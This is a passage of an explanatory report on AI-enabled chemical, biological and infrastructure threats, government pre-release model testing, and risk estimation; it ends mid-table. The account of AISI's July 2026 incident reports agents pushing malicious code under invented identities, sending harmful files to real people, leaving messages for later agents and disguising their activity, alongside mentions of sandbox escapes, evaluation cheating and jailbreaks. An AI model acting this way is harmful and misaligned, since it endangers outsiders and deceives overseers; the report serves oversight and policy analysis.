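Because chemical weapons don't reproduce, the harm they can do depends on the quantity used. An attacker must obtain enough starting material, make the weapon without poisoning himself, store it and spread it, and each stage requires purchases or equipment that other people may notice. Some biological agents multiply and a few spread from person to person, so a small amount could matter much more, and the attacker's knowledge is more important relative to his supplies. An AI model can provide knowledge but not the large quantities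 of restricted chemicals that a chemical attack would need.

International controls on chemical and biological weapons also differ. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Member states must declare certain chemicals and factories, and OPCW inspectors check them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate. An evaluator who tests only a model's chemical knowledge therefore misses many of the obstacles an attacker would face.

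The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came from a small drug-discovery company. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had set software for finding new medicines to favour toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. They ran the experiment for a Swiss conference on the security implications of new technology, and made none of the molecules.

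The experiment is better understood as an early warning than as evidence of current danger. People still cite it as evidence of current danger, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) put the 40,000 molecules in its headline in September. The experiment showed that software could quickly propose toxic molecules, but not that they were as toxic as predicted or that anyone could make and use them. Most attackers also don't need new molecules, since states developed extremely lethal chemical weapons decades ago without AI. A new molecule might be missing from the lists of controlled chemicals, but the Convention still bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

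Current government tests concentrate on general-purpose models. Experts scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions, ten points more than on its biology questions. Models beat the chemists by less than they beat the biologists, but the difference was shrinking quickly by late 2025. Experts scored 38% on the chemistry troubleshooting questions, and AISI reports that all the frontier models it now tests beat experts at troubleshooting. CAISI is also developing benchmarks to track how capable and useful chemical and biological models are.

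There is much less public evidence about chemical *uplift*. AISI's 4.7-fold figure, Zhang and colleagues' study and the Active Site trial all concern biology. So do the two uplift trials that Anthropic listed for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it discussed chemical risks separately. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's expert panels examined both kinds of weapon, but the automated tests in its weapons assessment covered only biology. One reason may be that developers consider biological weapons the greater danger. Anthropic has noted that every frontier developer's safety framework mentions biological risk. Chemistry exam scores are a poor substitute for uplift trials, which measure how much AI helps people with practical problems.

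The OPCW approaches AI as an arms control issue. In October 2024, it held a conference with Morocco in Rabat on AI and the Convention, and its scientific advisers later set up a temporary working group on the subject. The group studies how AI could help someone develop chemical weapons and how it could help inspectors, for example in analysing large amounts of data. It gives advice and, unlike AISI, doesn't test frontier models. But it brings in people who know which purchases and processes are signs of a weapons programme, and model evaluators need that knowledge to choose realistic tasks.

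### Does practical skill still stop attackers?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to building these weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* describes how even the Soviet and American weapons programmes struggled to pass practical know-how between teams. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own production plant. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have, and its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think existing controls are sufficient.

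Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the sceptics group very different skills under tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual contest in engineering organisms.

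Most of those students had teachers, stocked laboratories and years to learn, so their example shows that the skills are common, not that a person could easily learn them alone. Active Site's novices are better evidence, and they partly support both sides. More than half of those with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to require hands-on teaching. Yet only 6.6% completed all three core tasks. Basic technique seems to be a weaker barrier than many experts assumed, while completing a long series of different tasks remains hard. Jia and colleagues' most important claim, that the simplest routes don't need the harder skills, is difficult to check in public because publishing the details would be dangerous.

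The trial didn't test another barrier, which is acquiring equipment and supplies. Participants had an equipped laboratory and could request supplies, so they faced fewer obstacles than a real attacker would. But they had only 156 hours of laboratory time and couldn't study outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for a year and switch to each new model as it came out.

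The evidence favours the sceptics on mid-2025 models, because no public trial showed that AI enabled beginners to complete the whole laboratory sequence. This result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because some failures that seemed to come from poor manual skill were caused by bad advice, which newer models are less likely to give, and robots can take over some of the manual work. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could alter the biological threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

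Even a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't increase the number of attacks proportionally. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold increase in success with AI, in a repeat of Active Site's trial, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Repeating Active Site's trial with current models and some participants who already have laboratory training would do more to settle the dispute than another set of exam questions. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

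## Access, secrecy and containment in government testing

Government testers can download an open-weight model like anyone else, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release.

### What testers need from a developer

Testers need early access, because a warning is most useful while the company can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. They also need a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off, since a refusal may hide an ability that an attacker later finds a way to use. Testing the public version as well shows how hard it would be to get past the safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produced jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

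Testers also need plenty of computation, because agents get further with a larger token budget. AISI found that the budget changes how fast models appear to be improving. A tester limited to short runs may pass a model that a well-funded attacker could use much more effectively than the tester did. The company's engineers can explain how to set up the model and whether a poor score reflects a technical fault.

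Time is often the hardest thing for testers to get. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace on the Zero Energy range, 12 runs add up to three weeks of work, although testers can do several at once. They can't shorten trials with people in the same way. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, so a similar one wouldn't fit into a month of early access. Tests before release therefore have to rely mostly on questions, ranges and short exercises.

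Outside evaluators usually get limited access, information and time, so they can miss a dangerous ability. They can also overestimate one, for example if they never see the safeguards that the public version will have.

### The American and British arrangements

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint security research. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

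CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The number shows that companies cooperate, but not how thorough the evaluations were or whether they led any company to change its plans.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which lets evaluators from across the government take part in testing. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is secret and belongs to other agencies. A software tester can count how many chemistry questions a model gets right, but only someone familiar with real weapons programmes can judge whether an answer would help an attacker. AISI made the same argument for state testers in 2024.

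AISI's comparable partners in Britain include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research organisation) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to Kyle (2025) in *AI Security Institute*. He also said the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise, test models from any country and share its research with allies.

AISI's access depends partly on the US government. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this to *Politico*, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told *Politico* that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The request didn't end AISI's access to OpenAI's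 models, since the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. But the companies had already launched the September models when the story appeared, so any British warning about them would have come too late to affect the launch.

### How voluntary is American testing?

Working with CAISI is officially voluntary for companies. Cybersecurity Dive called the May agreements a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, and also considered making reviews compulsory.

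The executive order that followed in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. It stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

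That fairly describes the pressure on companies, because a developer that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market has a strong reason to agree when officials ask for early access. But a formal licensing system would normally also set out what a company must do to pass and how it could appeal, and the public doesn't know whether the American system does either.

The White House finalised its testing framework in August and previewed it to the leading companies, but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement in September. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the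 National Cyber Director had later declined to produce key documents.

### Compulsory powers in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without their providers' consent, restrict the models' sale and fine the providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

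The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers will be weakest before a model's release, when CAISI and AISI do some of their most useful work.

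A legal right to inspect a model doesn't give inspectors the skill to test it. A company's engineers may give more help to testers working under a voluntary agreement than to inspectors with a legal demand, but the company can leave a voluntary agreement when the results become inconvenient. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that government testing before release should be mandatory for the most advanced models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it doesn't want to mandate requirements, though the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards.

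### What should stay secret?

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. Attackers could use a detailed account of a model's abilities to decide which model to use and what to use it for. Weapons tests may draw on intelligence, and companies may share less if their rivals can read the results.

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published an assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, but it did not name the American models.

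ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November, CAISI (now CAISSI) had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, reports that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISI answers to the director of NIST. If the White House directs the testers and also presses companies over releases, it could influence both a test and the decision that depends on it. There is no public evidence that politics has changed a result, but outsiders can't see the results, so they would have little chance of noticing if it had.

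*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. The paper is mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Its argument is somewhat weaker for hacking tests, where testers can at least count the steps a model completes. But outsiders still need to know how the testers set up the network.

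AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows why publication is useful. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, describes the evaluation as a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Readers can correct that description only because AISI published the model's failure on its industrial range.

CEPA also notes that other governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. An ally that receives only the conclusion of a US test can't tell whether the testers used enough computation, or whether they tested the version that utilities and criminals in its own country will be able to buy.

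Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for the rules. A government could keep its biological tasks secret and still disclose which models it tests, how long testing may take and what kind of result would delay a release. The White House framework presumably covers matters like these, so security alone is a weak reason to withhold all of it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a more serious allegation, that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. The administration can't convincingly rebut this allegation while it refuses to release the documents, though the refusal doesn't prove the allegation.

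### AISI's July 2026 incident

A test can put the public at risk. In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents access to the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

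AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that helped later agents. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented harm.

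Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The remaining five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent (some agents used what earlier agents had left behind) and most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

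AISI's mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told them what they mustn't do on the internet, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in its account of the institute's technical report.

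AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests that it was trying to deceive the person, but an agent that believed the exchange was part of the exercise might have done the same. According to Scientific American, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

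AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. But the agents could reach the public without escaping, because AISI had given them internet access. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a test on 29 July in which a configuration mistake at the security company Irregular gave OpenAI's models internet access. The models attacked a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

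### Detection and reform

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. The team caught it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to monitor this test as it ran.

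AISI had some warning that agents might behave unexpectedly. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its operators was. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Both findings were reasons to reconsider open internet access, although neither showed that an agent would attack an outsider. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

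After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was ready to resume most of its testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designed them. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These controls can make a test less realistic, as the lack of internet access did on Zero Energy.

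AISI's account of the incident is unusually frank, but it comes from the institute itself. AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that summer that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real targets. In October, three American agencies, CISA, the NSA and CAISI, published voluntary guidance on such environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies recommend technical limits at several layers, so that one mistake doesn't expose the internet to the model, and monitoring tools outside the system under test. They also want companies to look for messages that agents may have left for one another, and to let external auditors examine their controls.

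The agencies warn against relying only on AI to supervise AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because their tests produce too many records for people to read. People can still decide in advance which events should stop a run automatically and which should call in a person.

Such decisions belong in a risk assessment for the particular test. Permission to use a laboratory or a model isn't enough, because the danger also depends on the task, the agent's tools and the number of runs. If each run has an independent chance $r$ of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in $n$ runs is

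$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If each run carried a 1% risk of an incident, 122 runs would have a 71% chance of producing at least one. A risk that seems tolerable for a single run may therefore be unacceptable for the whole test. Testers also need to reassess the risk for each new model. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

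Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs and have the authority to stop it. The American guidance calls for "shut down policies" and for senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart work. Executives can sensibly approve a restart once they understand the risks, but a supervisor who sees an agent contacting a stranger should be able to end the run without asking them. AISI's staff stopped everything within an hour, and the institute then spent about two months making the changes it wanted before resuming most of its tests.

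## From test results to estimates of risk

A test shows what a model can do under the testers' conditions. The managers of a water utility need to know how likely an attack is to harm the town's supply, and how much AI has changed the odds. To estimate that, analysts also have to make assumptions about the attacker and the target, which takes a good deal of judgement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual method, threat modelling. Analysts choose a severe outcome and work out who might cause it, with what skills and resources. They list the stages the attacker must complete and look for bottlenecks, the stages that stop most attackers. Then they ask where AI would help the attacker. The Forum also recommends writing down the assumptions and revising them as new evidence arrives.

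### An invented attack on a water utility

Suppose a criminal gang wants to wreck a town's pumps. It must get into the office network, take over an administrator's account, cross to the OT, gain control of a PLC, and then damage a pump in spite of the plant's protective equipment. Analysts give the gang a 50% chance at each of the first four stages and 2% at the last. Its chance of completing the attack is

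$$0.5^4 \times 0.02 = 0.00125,$$

or 0.125%. Now suppose an AI agent raises each of the first four stages to 90%:

$$0.9^4 \times 0.02 \approx 0.013.$$

The gang's overall chance of success is now about 1.3%, ten times what it was. But no further improvement in those four stages can raise it above 2%, because the gang would still fail the last stage 98% of the time. If AI also raised the chance of passing the last stage to 20%, the overall chance would rise to 13%.

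A probability of 50% can at most double, while one of 2% could rise fiftyfold, so a mistake about the last stage could matter far more than a mistake about any other. Most of the test evidence, however, concerns the earlier stages. On the Zero Energy range, for example, the models only had to gain administrative control, which the gang would do before it reached the OT. Zorz lists this narrow goal among the test's limits.

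Analysts also have to account for how often attackers try, whether defenders stop them and how bad the result would be:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times p \times (1-d) \times H.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance of completing every stage if nobody intervenes, $d$ is the chance that defenders intervene in time, and $H$ is the average harm from a completed attack. If gangs make 40 attempts a year across the country and defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, they wreck a plant about once in 40 years without AI and once in four years with it. If cheap agents also increase attempts to 400 a year, the gangs wreck two or three plants a year. The 2% ceiling applies to each attempt, so it does not limit the total number of plants wrecked.

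Real attack attempts are hard to count. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the security company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025. The attempts to change data all came from one machine. Attacks therefore seem constant and almost always unsuccessful if an analyst counts every read request as an attack, but rare if the analyst counts only attempts to change data.

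The harm is also uncertain, because the worst attacks may fail. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Analysts who count only actual damage would miss most of that danger.

### Why the stages are rarely independent

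The probabilities of success at each stage of an attack can be multiplied together if each one is the chance of success for attackers who have already completed the earlier stages. Researchers often have only separate estimates for each stage, averaged over all attackers. Multiplying those averages assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful when the same gang has to complete all of them.

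Suppose half of the gangs are experts who complete each of the first four stages 90% of the time, and half are amateurs who manage 10%. The average is still 50%. Suppose also that the experts have a 4% chance at the last stage and the amateurs have none, which keeps that average at 2%. The average chance of completing the whole attack is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^4 \times 0.04\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1^4 \times 0\right) \approx 0.013,$$

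or 1.3% instead of 0.125%. An analyst who multiplied the averages would be wrong by a factor of ten, which is as large as the whole effect of AI in the first example.

Targets create the same problem, since a utility with weak passwords has probably also neglected to separate its networks. Dependence can also help defenders, because an agent that rushes through the early stages may set off alarms that make the later ones harder. Some attackers can also skip stages, as hackers did in July 2026 when they reached water utilities' PLCs directly from the internet.

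Analysts can deal with some of this by making separate estimates for skilled and unskilled attackers and for each route into the plant. That makes the model more realistic but gives analysts more numbers to guess.

### Is knowledge of the plant the hard stage?

An article in Help Net Security argues that attackers don't understand industrial machinery and so have seldom wrecked plants. It draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary methods such as phishing and ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery.

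In the clearest case, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in the refrigeration system and wrecked its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but the intruder apparently also knew which settings would destroy the compressors. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the campaign to a group directed by the Iranian state.

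The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. A coding mistake made it delete itself before it did anything, and its makers had left the sabotage functions unfinished. This is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. The makers knew they wanted to tamper with chlorine and pressure, and they failed partly because of bad programming, which AI models are good at correcting. The last stage of their attack might therefore be easier to improve than one that depends on years of engineering experience.

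The third case is a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified hacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 in a campaign that breached nine Mexican government bodies. At the utility, the hacker was looking for data to steal until learning that the network was connected to the operational technology (OT). Claude identified the connection as a valuable target and tried to guess its passwords, but failed. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, found no evidence that the hacker saw anything inside the OT.

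Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that Claude supplied the missing ingredient. Recognising an industrial connection helps an attacker cross from the office network to the OT, the third stage of the invented attack, but Claude showed no knowledge of how to break a pump. The Frenos study is better evidence that AI could help with the last stage. Three models in it wrote successful plans for industrial attacks about 90% of the time, though nobody carried out the plans. Claude Mythos Preview also completed the simulated industrial attack in AISI's Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts. But the range's designers had made sure the attack was possible, and a real plant's relief valves may make it impossible.

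Knowledge of the plant is probably still the bottleneck for an attacker who wants to destroy particular equipment, but it matters much less to one who only wants to interrupt the service. At the food plant, the intruder also changed a controller's login details and locked the operators out. This requires no knowledge of refrigeration, and it may be all that a gang seeking a ransom needs to do. Analysts therefore have to identify the bottleneck separately for each outcome.

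### What "Critical" means

AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four types. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is based on something a model can do, and an outcome threshold on a harmful scenario it could help bring about. A risk threshold, the most direct approach, is a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm. It requires estimates like those for the invented gang, which developers can't yet make reliably.

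Most developers have set capability thresholds for hacking, usually based on whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could carry out a whole attack by itself. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significantly" means. It also notes that developers' frameworks generally ignore highly skilled attackers, who could do the most harm. That is a serious omission if, as in the example with two kinds of gang, only experts can complete the last stage.

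The details differ between companies. In February 2026, Amazon's threshold concerned a moderately skilled person finding valuable new flaws and automating their use. Meta's first threshold was the automated takeover of a company-sized network that followed best practice, such as by being fully updated. The Zero Energy result comes close to this threshold, but the network lacked recent updates, so Meta could reasonably argue that a model with the same result hadn't crossed it.

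On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The company said the model could attack well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

The rating commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* reports that the company was already adding them, by restricting access and increasing its monitoring, when preliminary tests suggested only that Astra might reach the threshold. This is a sensible use of a capability threshold, because a company that waited for a reliable estimate of risk would act too late.

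But the rating is not an estimate of risk, because it doesn't cover how many people will try to misuse Astra, how often the safeguards will fail, or whether the model has the knowledge needed to damage a pump. A "Critical" model with strong safeguards may add less to expected harm than a weaker model that anyone can download and use without safeguards.

### The NCSC's forecasts

British intelligence analysts express probabilities in standard terms. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate range for each:

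| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements don't come from numerical data, and an exact figure would look too precise. They rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, to show how good the evidence is and how easily the judgement might change. An analyst can consider an event highly likely and still have low confidence in that estimate.

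*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC, in its annual review on 3 November 2026, judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the standard scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%. Constantin reports that the NCSC considered it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their hacking by then. The NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

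The ransomware forecast is less alarming than it sounds, because a single attack that locked one water company's billing computers would fulfil it, even if the water kept flowing. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) conveys the probability fairly, but a reader of the headline could easily imagine a blackout. The forecast also covers the whole country, so the risk to any one utility is much lower.

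An earlier forecast by the NCSC was even more cautious. Its latest assessment in June was that attackers were highly likely to use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology by 2028, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. Two months later, American agencies reported that hackers were already using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers.

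The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its full assessment of the period to 2028, combines classified intelligence with public sources and information from industry. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, but they will be able to see whether the ransomware attack happens. That is an improvement on the NCSC's previous assessment, for the period to 2027. Its first key judgement, that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of hacking more effective and efficient, was so general that it would be hard to prove wrong.

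The agency responded to Zero Energy on 1 December with a blog post by Peter Haigh, which used looser language. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. "Possible" on its own isn't one of the standard terms, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 40%. The statement is also about what the models *could* do, so it isn't a prediction of how many companies attackers will break into.

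The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable and that Zero Energy didn't prove AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. It also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI reporting that suggests they are four to six months behind. With that lag, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May.

The NCSC was firmer in its practical advice, telling organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date and that they should install updates on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. In the invented example, the old estimates for the first four stages would need revising.

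### Attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as a working exploit, and can keep trying until it does. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer. It also works on live systems, where a mistake can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to consider each risky action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence.

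Chismon's argument applies especially well to a water utility. An agent that cuts off a suspicious controller might stop an intruder, but it might instead shut down the pumps during a fire. He proposes judging each automated action by factors such as how far its effects reach and whether staff can reverse it. By that standard, AI could safely summarise threat reports for staff long before it could safely control the utility's equipment.

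The NCSC's annual review is more hopeful, predicting that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They can also search it for weaknesses before an attacker does. In a British government trial called Project DROMOS, AI found hundreds of potential security problems in live government systems, some of them critical. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for such weaknesses across the economy, including in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

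The two positions are compatible, because the review also warns that defenders will need investment and discipline to realise their advantage. Chismon is more convincing about the present. The review's argument is weakest for small utilities, which own their networks but may have nobody to monitor them.

The figures in early autumn seemed to favour defenders. Software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but Martin wrote in September that attacks had not risen comparably. By early November, the developers of Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and experts still hadn't observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin. Even so, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

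The gap might mean that defenders were finding the flaws first, that attackers needed time to catch up, or that attackers didn't need new flaws. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. A patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Google found a system called exploit_agent that used patches to find flaws in this way. Faster patching could therefore increase the danger to a utility that has to wait weeks before it can shut down its equipment to update it.

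On 24 November the NCSC reported a rise in AI-driven attacks, and a week later CISA reported incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools. These later reports weakened the reassuring explanation. Google's August count of exploited zero-day flaws had already been evidence against it, although 22 flaws in a month is very few compared with the thousands that software makers were fixing.

This evidence justifies higher estimates of the number of attempts and, together with Zero Energy, of an attacker's chances inside an office network. It doesn't show how much exploitation has risen overall, because some of the AI-driven attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out by hand. There is no comparable new evidence about the last stage, damaging the plant itself.

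## What makes AI in critical infrastructure high-risk

Infrastructure operators use AI for jobs ranging from predicting next week's demand to switching equipment on and off. A mistake in some of these jobs wastes a little money, while in others it could injure people or leave a city without power. Lawmakers have tried to define which uses are dangerous, and their definitions differ.

### Where operators use AI

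In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries sort AI uses by their place in the Purdue Model. The model is a standard map of an industrial network, running from sensors and valves at level 0 to business offices at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models, which forecast a value or flag an unusual one, are mostly used at levels 0 to 3. Some newer programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run small models, for example to detect faults or balance loads. At higher levels, models estimate when a machine will need maintenance or recommend actions to operators. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, are typically used in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the operational technology.

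The agencies list established and potential uses together, so their map doesn't show how common each use is. Better evidence is scarce. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed American government reports and research papers and found no explicit example of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in OT, partly because operators feared causing errors. They also found no current AI use in water utilities' OT, but their sources on water were old and thin, so this is weak evidence of what the utilities were doing. By December 2025 some OT devices came with AI built in. A utility can therefore acquire AI just by replacing a worn-out controller, and the new one may need an internet connection to work.

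### Ranking the uses

The harm a mistake can do depends largely on how much control the AI has over the physical process, how quickly its output takes effect, whether staff can undo the result, and how many people rely on the equipment. The table ranks six common uses roughly from least to most dangerous.

| Use | Authority | Time before a mistake takes effect | Can staff undo it? | People affected |
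|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Suggests repairs | Days to months | Usually, until the part fails | Those who rely on one machine |
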